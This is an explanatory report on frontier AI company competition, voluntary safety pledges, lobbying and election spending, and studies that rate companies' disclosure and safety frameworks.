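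Secrecy about capabilities makes pacing harder in this model. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a new system, it can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. In part of the middle range, pacing lasts only if the rival's delay in reacting is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay by tracking progress inside each company. Frontier companies release new systems often and can change their plans in response to rivals, so this model probably fits them better than one in which each company chooses only once.

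Companies could also publish the research itself. In Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), if all companies publish their capability findings at once, none can get ahead, so they slow down as much as they would under a common rule. Gan accepts that real companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and that foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

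### Do the premises hold?

The case for a race to the bottom assumes that a delay does a company considerable commercial harm. OpenAI probably lost only weeks of sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic survived holding back Mythos. Askell and colleagues also doubt that AI development has an endpoint. Companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, in which case a company with a comfortable lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

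Gan's model gives a rough estimate of what a short delay might cost. Three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. On those numbers, a company one month behind two level rivals would have about a 31.7% chance of winning, instead of 33.3%. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, the month would cost the company about $16 billion in expected value.

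Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. Under a common rule, the threshold is 0.25 percentage points. For a racing company, it is about 8.3 points. The difference comes mostly from the contest for the prize, and the rest comes from each company counting only a third of the hazard it adds. In these calculations, racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while companies under a common rule take 69 months, with a 6% chance.

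Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive would have to be for companies to race like this. It does not forecast that they will or provide evidence that they do. It also leaves out customer revenue, so it omits most of the Amodeis' argument that caution attracts business.

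*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier AI executives may cut corners to be first even if being first brings no real advantage, because they seem to believe that it does.

Rivals also may not press ahead when one company slows down. In Gan's main example, a small slowdown by one company leaves the others' speed unchanged, and a large one makes them slow down somewhat. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, finds that a state that is behind and not very capable won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. One company's restraint can therefore do some good, although in Gan's model it achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

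Another premise is that companies bear too little of the loss from accidents. The stag hunt above assumed that a company that rushed alone would lose 2. If it could pass more than half of this loss on to others, its payoff from rushing alone would again exceed 3, and the game would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Besides punishing carelessness, liability and regulation can therefore create the conditions in which trust is enough for companies to cooperate.

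Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause. AI companies face weaker pressure of this kind, but its strength varies with the type of accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality, but that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes. So a race may preserve or even improve a chatbot's reliability while weakening precautions that customers would never notice.

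Companies also compete repeatedly, which should help them cooperate. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds, and each stays cautious until the other rushes, then rushes forever. A company that rushes first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. This leaves it worse off if it values each round at more than a third of the one before. If its rival takes two rounds to notice, it gets 4 twice, and rushing leaves it worse off only if it values each round at more than about 58% of the one before. Quick detection therefore matters even when the companies are patient. But a company that expects its next model to decide the contest permanently has no later rounds to consider. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a game played once.

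There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had expected fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference.

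In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. They also tended to take more risks when they were behind, although this result was statistically weaker. Both findings fit the theory, but the players were individuals risking only their own winnings. A company has a board, lawyers and safety staff who might slow it down, and it can put strangers at risk, which nobody in the experiment could do.

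Believing the theory too readily can do harm. An executive who is sure that rivals will rush has an excuse to rush first, and rivals who expect this will do the same. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting exaggerated beliefs about how much companies' interests conflict.

A company that blames its rivals for its haste should at least want rules that bind them too, but how much those rules help depends on their design. In Gan's model, audits like those in the White House Accord don't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed. Even requiring every company to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25% would lower the model's chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, partly because companies would respond by racing faster.

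## The case that voluntary pledges mainly serve reputation and influence

Many critics doubt the race explanation's assumption that companies mean their pledges but struggle to keep them. Some think the pledges are publicity, and others think they are part of a bid for rules that would shut out competitors. People often make both accusations at once, but the accusations lead to opposite policies. If the pledges are publicity, governments should replace them with law. If large companies want laws that only they can afford to obey, governments should be wary of the laws those companies propose.

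Two heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer protection agency, have raised different concerns about AI companies. Lina Khan, who chaired it under President Biden, called self-regulation by big tech "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, is more worried about what the companies want from Congress. Speaking for himself in September 2026, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when AI companies request both new regulation and an exemption from competition law, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

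### Promises as publicity

Transparency washing is a form of safetywashing in which a company publishes a lot of information but little that would let anyone hold it to account. For example, a company could publish hundreds of pages of test results, leave out the tests that went badly, and look more open than a competitor that reported all its results in ten pages.

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worried that talk of safety gives exploitative and harmful AI a "veneer of safety". This criticism would apply even to a company that kept every promise it made about bioweapons and cyberattacks, if its products did harm that the promises never covered.

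The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* applied similar doubts to the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale. The prospectus mentions the "Company Purpose" of benefiting humanity 42 times in 318 pages, and also warns that Anthropic may not achieve it. The columnist compared this purpose to Google's motto, "Don't be evil". Seven years after Google went public, the FTC accused it of deceiving users about privacy. But prospectuses always contain warnings. Google's founders may also have meant their motto when they adopted it, so the comparison is better evidence that good intentions fade than that they were never there.

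Pledges can also help a company avoid regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine safety techniques and tests as "mechanisms of legal influence". A company that can point to its own safeguards can argue that a law would be redundant or should defer to voluntary standards the company helped write. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, remarks that companies designed the commitments to be voluntary. But governments share the responsibility, because they asked for the pledges and accepted them without penalties.

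### Rules as a barrier to competitors

In regulatory capture, special interests bend government action to their advantage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this need not involve corruption. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how it can happen innocently when officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, since in AI those people mostly work for a few large companies with a stake in the answer.

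A large company can gain from a law that costs it money if the law costs its competitors a larger share of their sales. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so it would pay less than 0.1% of its annual sales. A start-up with annual sales of $50 million would pay 40%, and might never enter the market.

Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His fellow commissioner Mark Meador had told senators in 2025 that powerful companies asking for regulation are often really asking for "entrenchment of their own monopoly power", according to TechTarget's *Trump wants to axe rules affecting business competition*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a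 small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026) also objected to the waiver, calling the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, in the Washington Monthly.

Advocates of open models and small developers make their own version of this argument. The newsletter AI Central argues that the White House Accord describes controls its signatories already have. If Congress later made it law, those companies would already comply, while developers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) would have to build the controls from scratch. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warns that regulation could entrench big companies at the expense of "little tech". It would rather regulate harmful uses of AI than the development of models, as its head of AI policy explained in The Cognitive Revolution's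 *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*.

These critics have interests too. Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticised, and a16z invests in start-ups. Ferguson opposed broad AI regulation before Anthropic asked for its exemption. In April 2026 he told senators that comprehensive early rules like the European Union's were "a recipe for killing innovation" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). This doesn't make the argument wrong, but Ferguson might have objected to the same rules whoever proposed them.

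In August, Ferguson called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If so, the leading companies don't yet have lasting protection from competitors, but they have good reason to want it.

In August the Trump administration told developers that its voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models, according to sources cited in Mint's *Trump accuses Congress of seeking to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’*. The tests would therefore mainly burden companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep their best models closed.

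### Lobbying and election money

Most research on AI companies' influence has found them pushing for less regulation, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use regulation to keep out competitors. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce weak regulation, none at all, or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen of them mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned advocacy.

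AIAL's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* examines 100 news articles published around the negotiation of the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. It identifies 249 examples that fit patterns of capture, and "regulation stifles innovation" is among the most prominent arguments. News coverage can show which arguments companies use, but not whether officials acted on them.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for a kind of regulatory capture in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The comments alone therefore give little support to the theory.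 But the researchers excluded attached reports, where companies might put technical material, and companies can also reach officials in other ways.

Companies can also lobby officials directly. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports record federal lobbying spending from July to September 2026: $2.15 million by the chipmaker Nvidia, $2.11 million by Anthropic and $1.53 million by OpenAI. The $7.5 million in the title is a watchdog's estimate. The companies use different accounting methods, so their figures aren't exactly comparable. In the same quarter of 2023, Anthropic had just registered to lobby and spent at least $50,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

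Lobbying spending has grown strikingly, but the sums are small for these companies. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), or about $1 for every $4,600 of revenue. The filings list topics, but they don't show whether a company supported or opposed a provision, or whether it got what it wanted, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). OpenAI, for instance, lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information, although its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

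Election spending is larger and easier to interpret. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections, took opposite sides in the 2026 midterms:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | A single, light national framework |
| Main known backers | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz's founders; OpenAI president Greg Brockman |
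| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which noted that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and that two of its races were still undecided. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's fundraising group raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. That is about eleven times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. OpenAI is not among the main known donors, and both companies stress that the groups are independent of them. Still, OpenAI's policy chief helped conceive Leading the Future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

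Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described the bill as it then stood: it would make AI companies publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and would prohibit the release of high-risk models. The requirements on safety plans and high-risk models resemble what companies had promised in Seoul. The group said it objected to a patchwork of state laws, and that is a coherent reason to prefer a federal law. But donors who wanted the Seoul promises kept could have asked for a better bill instead of spending $8 million to defeat Bores.

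OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded different sides in the debate over strict rules, which makes it harder to argue that the large companies are together using regulation to keep out competitors. If strict rules would protect all of them, both should have funded the same side. It is still possible that only Anthropic expects to benefit.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is one that an insincere company would lose more than it gained by sending.

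Suppose a company that signs a pledge people believe gains benefits worth $10 million, in customers, recruits and goodwill from officials. Keeping the pledge costs a sincere company $6 million, because it wanted to do some of the work anyway, and costs an insincere company $15 million. If companies have to keep their pledges, the sincere company gains $4 million by signing and the insincere one would lose $5 million, so only the sincere company signs. If nobody checks, the insincere company also signs, does nothing and gets the full $10 million, so outsiders can't tell from the pledge which company is sincere.

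Now suppose outsiders catch a broken pledge with probability q, and a company that they catch gets no benefit from the pledge and loses a further L. An empty promise pays if

(1 − q) × 10 > qL, or q < 10/(10 + L).

If the insincere company's loss from exposure, L, is 10, the chance of exposure has to reach 50% to deter it. If L is 40, a 20% chance is enough. Weak checks can therefore deter a company with a lot to lose.

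Florida was already suing OpenAI when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same, so the decision isn't a clear signal of motives other than profit.

### Four predictions

If companies make pledges mainly for credit, they should behave differently from companies that are sincere but under competitive pressure.

| What the publicity view predicts | Why | What a sincere company under pressure would do |
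|---|---|---|
| Pledges restate existing practice | Promising what it already does brings a company praise for free | Promise some new and burdensome steps, at least if its rivals do too |
| Disclosure is thinnest where it is commercially sensitive | Openness about harmless subjects costs least | Give sensitive facts to a regulator or evaluator in confidence |
| Promises lapse when they bind | Keeping them now costs more than the credit is worth | Keep them while it has a comfortable lead, and explain any retreat |
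| Companies resist verification and enforcement | Checks expose empty promises | Welcome checks that also cover its rivals |

Pledges that restate existing practice are the weakest of these signs that reputation is the main motive, because a careful company may promise only what it knows it can do, and a written promise can still stop it from backsliding. Lapsed promises are ambiguous too, since pressure to keep up with rivals could also lead companies to drop them. The timing of a lapse matters most, because competition doesn't explain why a company would drop a promise when no rival is close.

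Resistance to verification is better evidence for telling these views apart. In the stag hunt described in the previous section, a sincere company wants inspections because they let it trust its rivals enough to be cautious, while a company making empty promises wants to avoid them. A company seeking a moat should welcome enforcement, as long as smaller competitors find it harder to comply. Resistance to enforcement is therefore evidence for the publicity view and against the moat view.

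The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" and was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. This fits the view that such statements mainly serve publicity, because supporting regulation in general commits a company to nothing until someone writes a bill. But by September 2026, according to AI Central, OpenAI had dropped its opposition to California's safety bills.

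### Whether the motive matters

Voluntary pledges can make AI safer even when companies make them from mixed motives. A company that hires outside testers to improve its image still gets its model tested, and the testers may find a fault. A published promise also gives employees and journalists something to hold the company to. False promises may carry some legal risk, since Ferguson says the FTC's work on AI concentrates on companies whose marketing claims more than their products deliver.

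This reply fails if the pledge replaces a law that would have done more. Suppose a law would prevent half of some harm, a pledge alone would prevent a tenth, and the law has a 40% chance of passing without the pledge. The expected reduction in harm without the pledge is then 20%. If the pledge lowers the law's chances to 25%, the expected reduction is still 20% (0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%), so the pledge makes no difference, and if it lowers them further, the expected harm is greater than it would have been without the pledge.

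Defenders also point out that a company can lose a valuable reputation for safety. In the terms above, a company that has built its name on caution has a large L. Staff can impose part of that loss. After the campaign against Bores, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's support for Leading the Future that he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. But they could object because they knew about the donation. Reputation gives a company much less reason to keep a promise about training or internal tests if nobody outside would find out about a breach.

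### When a company asks for binding rules

The most persuasive reply is that some companies have asked for laws that would cost them money. Amodei wants mandatory audits and limits on the pace of development, and Anthropic has spent heavily to elect people who might pass such laws. Under the race explanation, a company could sincerely want these laws because they would bind its rivals too.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a similar benefit between a company that builds a general-purpose model and specialists who adapt it. Suitable safety standards for both act as a commitment mechanism that makes the product safer and better than it would be without regulation. Weak standards for the specialists alone can make it less safe, which counts against a16z's preference for regulating use instead of development.

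A company that wanted regulation to shield it from competitors would also ask for it. If a law would protect Anthropic in this way, spending $40 million to elect the law's supporters is an investment that an insincere company would make too. The details of the rules Anthropic asks for are therefore better evidence of its sincerity than the request itself, however much it spends.

A company that wants regulation to shield it from competitors can be expected to favor rules that cost every developer the same and to oppose exemptions for small ones. Amodei's call in January for transparency laws that apply to frontier companies fits this motive poorly, since such laws would presumably leave most start-ups alone. Opposition to an exemption for open-weight models would be harder to interpret, because a sincere company might also worry about a dangerous model that anyone can download.

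The leading company's support for a general slowdown is weak evidence of sincerity, because it stays in front if every company slows down equally. Ferguson's suspicion is most plausible in this case, especially if the companies also get permission to coordinate. If the limits applied only to the most capable models, competitors could catch up while the leader waited. It would be hard to accuse the leader of capture if it lobbied for such a rule and kept supporting it as its lead shrank.

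Outsiders would also need to know what companies ask for in private. A company can praise a bill in public while its lobbyists try to weaken the fines or narrow the audits. Outsiders can't learn this from lobbying filings, but they could from the amendments a company sends to legislators.

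## How much companies disclose and how many promises they keep

Researchers who check whether AI companies keep their pledges mostly have to rely on what the companies publish, so their results partly reflect how much each company discloses. Whether a company kept a pledge should still be easier to find out than why it made the pledge.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests. One test is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model's weights. A company passed a test if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show it was doing what it had promised.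 Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole group settled the disagreements.

The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract of Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The averages also differed widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
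|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 55% |
| Share information on dangers | 53% |
| Test models for dangers | 35% |
| Build AI for society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

The 92% is flattering, because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of these passed by default. The other eight averaged 84%. At the bottom of the table, 11 of the 16 companies got nothing for protecting model weights. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 23% for this commitment. The difference is Palantir, which they count among the 11 in one place and give full marks in another.)

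On public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five reported their safety evaluations.

A company could fail a test because it broke its promise, or because it kept the promise but published nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights, since the description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could probably disclose more without weakening their security, because at least one company passed each test on weight security.

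Wang and colleagues also gave credit for useful steps even if a company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores measure how many promises a member of the public could confirm from a company's own documents, so the true share of kept promises could be higher or lower.

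A company that is sincere about its pledges can share sensitive information with a government in confidence, even if it won't publish it. Wang and colleagues found evidence of such sharing for only two of 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed to let a government body, the US AI Safety Institute, test their models. The lack of evidence for the other 14 fits the view that pledges are mainly publicity, though some of them may have shared information without announcing it.

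### What happened when researchers asked

IBM's transparency score of 95 and xAI's 14, mentioned earlier, come from the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile it by checking whether each company discloses 100 items of information, from the sources of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. They have published three editions:

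| Edition | Average score | Companies scored | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 40 | 13 | The companies for 7, the researchers for 6 |

For the second edition, the researchers kept the same 100 items but asked each company to submit a report on them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) say in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the companies published new information on 16.6 items on average, which explains much of the 21-point rise. Several clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data, and several disclosed their computing power use for the first time.

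Companies kept some harmless information to themselves until a few academics asked for it and promised to publish the scores. This is some evidence against the theory of unravelling. If buyers punished silence, companies would already have published anything that was easy to disclose and did not count against them. It also supports the view of Bommasani, who worked on both this index and the White House study, that companies could disclose a good deal more with little difficulty.

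Seven companies agreed to submit reports for the 2025 edition, fewer than for the previous one. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy.

The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much less open companies became. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items and changed another 36, often to make them stricter. A company used to get a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even one as general as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also scored some new companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, and had to compile six of the reports themselves. Those six scored about half as much as the others, partly because outsiders can't find unpublished information, and perhaps also because secretive companies are less likely to take part.

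Nine companies appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. Wan and colleagues give figures for eight of the nine changes, and the average fall across those eight was only about six points. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35.

Scores fell most at Mistral, a French company (from 55 to 18), and Meta (from 60 to 31). Mistral had submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so its fall partly reflects the change in method. Its main model had also changed from an open-weight model to a closed-weight one. Meta's fall is harder to attribute to the change in method, because Meta submitted a report both times. It published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model in 2025, and no longer disclosed some things it had disclosed for Llama 2, such as which behaviours it had trained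 the model to avoid.

Some companies also disclosed slightly less on items that had not changed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.

### What companies leave out

Companies disclose the least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. On average, they disclosed 15% of the items on training data properties and 26% of those on computing power. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests, and such overlap can make a model's score misleadingly high.

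Companies also disclose less about risks than about capabilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while publishing risks could encourage lawsuits. Companies therefore bear the cost of disclosure, c in the earlier example, when they publish the information that the public most needs.

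Companies give reasons for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same reason for 27 of the 100 items, that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. Google was more specific, arguing, for instance, that exact figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers reverse-engineer its methods.

Other companies disclosed the same facts and stayed in business. IBM got every point for training data and computing power. It may have less to lose, though, since it estimates its model cost about $10 million to build, while a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which fits the Amodeis' argument that business customers reward trustworthy companies. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39.

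The average score was 40. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, had similar scores, between 31 and 46, which put them in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, public rankings can prevent the worst secrecy without making the leading companies open.

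### What safety frameworks commit companies to

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which is easy to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 companies had published one and that six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had promised to but had not.

Stelling and colleagues then rated the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are acceptable, what it does about them and who is in charge. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm promise than for a statement that the company "may consider" something. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere had the lowest score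 at 8%.

These scores look terrible, but Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately demanding standard. The nuclear and aviation industries have had decades to learn from accidents, and nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. If one company adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion, it would score 54%, three times the median. Some of these practices are quite ordinary:

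- G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, has a committee of senior managers for AI risk and promises annual external audits of whether it follows its framework.
- Anthropic has an executive responsible for its framework, and its staff can report breaches to this person anonymously.
- OpenAI has an internal group that reviews the evidence on each model's risks. A committee of its board can review management's decisions, and the board itself can reverse them.
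- Naver, a South Korean company, promises to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold.
- xAI puts numbers on the misuse it wants to prevent, such as attacks that kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The gap between typical and best practice is largest in governance, where the median score is 20% and the combined best practices would score 75%. A company can appoint a risk committee or an auditor without a scientific breakthrough, so the immaturity of the field is a poor excuse for not having one, though it is a better excuse for low scores in risk analysis, where even the combined best practices would score 39%.

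In all 12 frameworks, no company states what probability of catastrophe it would refuse to accept, and none promises to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression.

Stelling and colleagues rated companies' written frameworks, but a company may do more or less than its framework promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. A company with careful staff but a short framework would score too low. The ratings also involve judgement, and SaferAI, the group that produced them, had helped G42 write the framework that ranked third. Companies have since rewritten some frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that revisions sometimes weakened a commitment without a clear explanation.

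### A broader safety grade

A panel of experts graded nine companies in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its choice of areas reflects that aim. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers also found that the leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause.

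The companies did best on sharing information, where the highest grade was B+ and none failed. They did worst on "existential safety", which concerns AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The highest grade in that category was D+, and six of the nine companies failed. The grades suggest that a company can be fairly open about its work and still lack a convincing plan for the most serious risks.

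Companies' rankings can change quickly. Meta received some of the worst grades in the December 2025 edition (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth by July, while xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. Ranks are relative, so a company can rise because others got worse.

The four sets of ratings broadly agree about which companies are near the top and which are near the bottom:

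| Company | White House tests passed | Transparency score, 2025 | Safety framework score | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | 33% | C |
| Google, including DeepMind | 77% | 41 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | 21% | Fourth of nine |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | 18 | None published | F |

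This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters read many of the same documents. A company that writes well about safety will tend to score well in all four columns, whatever its internal practices. The order of the middle-ranked companies depends on what the raters count. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta just above Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments, while the experts who considered a wider range of evidence placed Google DeepMind higher.

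### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these ratings concern models the public can use. Wang and colleagues looked at each company's flagship model, and Wan and colleagues left out developers that had released no model in 2025. A company could score well in the transparency index while disclosing nothing about a more capable model that only its own staff use.

This gap is serious because an unreleased model can still be dangerous. A thief could steal it, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, with no misuse by customers.

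Two items in the index give some idea of how companies use computing power internally. One is how much a company used to build its model, including experiments, and only IBM and Writer disclosed it. The other is how a company divides its computing power between teams. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed neither, nor any of the other seven items on computing power. Outsiders therefore can't learn from the index how much computing power Anthropic and OpenAI use to make models safer, compared with making them more capable.

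Safety frameworks cover more of what happens before release. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI promised to halt development at its most dangerous capability threshold, and Meta promised to test its safeguards on models it did not intend to release. California law now requires large developers to cover internal use in the frameworks they publish. But a framework only describes what a company plans to do, so outsiders cannot learn from it which unreleased models the staff are using, how much freedom those models have or what has gone wrong.

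The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults from press reports after OpenAI cancelled a planned release. A company that never meant to sell a model would have no cancelled launch to explain, so it would have less reason to mention the model's faults.

### Did the pledges change anything?

Even a perfect score on the White House commitments would not show that the commitments had worked, because companies had commercial reasons to do some of what they promised. All 16 described their models' capabilities, for example, and they would surely have done that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and only once, after signing. To estimate what the pledge added, they would also have needed scores from before the companies signed or from companies that never did.

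Differences between signatories suggest that signing the commitments may not have added much. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before data collection ended, so the first group's extra two months probably explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That fits the publicity view, but the same gap could appear if governments approached the most safety-minded companies first.

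There is better evidence that outside scrutiny increases disclosure. The 2024 transparency index compared companies on the same items before and after the researchers asked for information, and companies newly disclosed an average of 16.6 items. A similar but smaller change followed in 2025, when the researchers sent companies their draft scores. The average score rose by almost 10 points after the companies clarified, corrected or added information.

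Protection of model weights may be another example. Eleven of the 16 companies in the White House study had published no adequate evidence on it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures to prevent theft, and Wan and colleagues say that the index prompted some of these disclosures. The two studies covered different companies and applied different standards, so the figures don't measure a trend. They also don't show whether the companies had improved their security or only started to describe it.

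None of the four sets of ratings tests whether companies with higher scores have safer models. Stelling and colleagues state that the link between better frameworks and lower risk is an assumption. In *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), eWeek likewise cautioned that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

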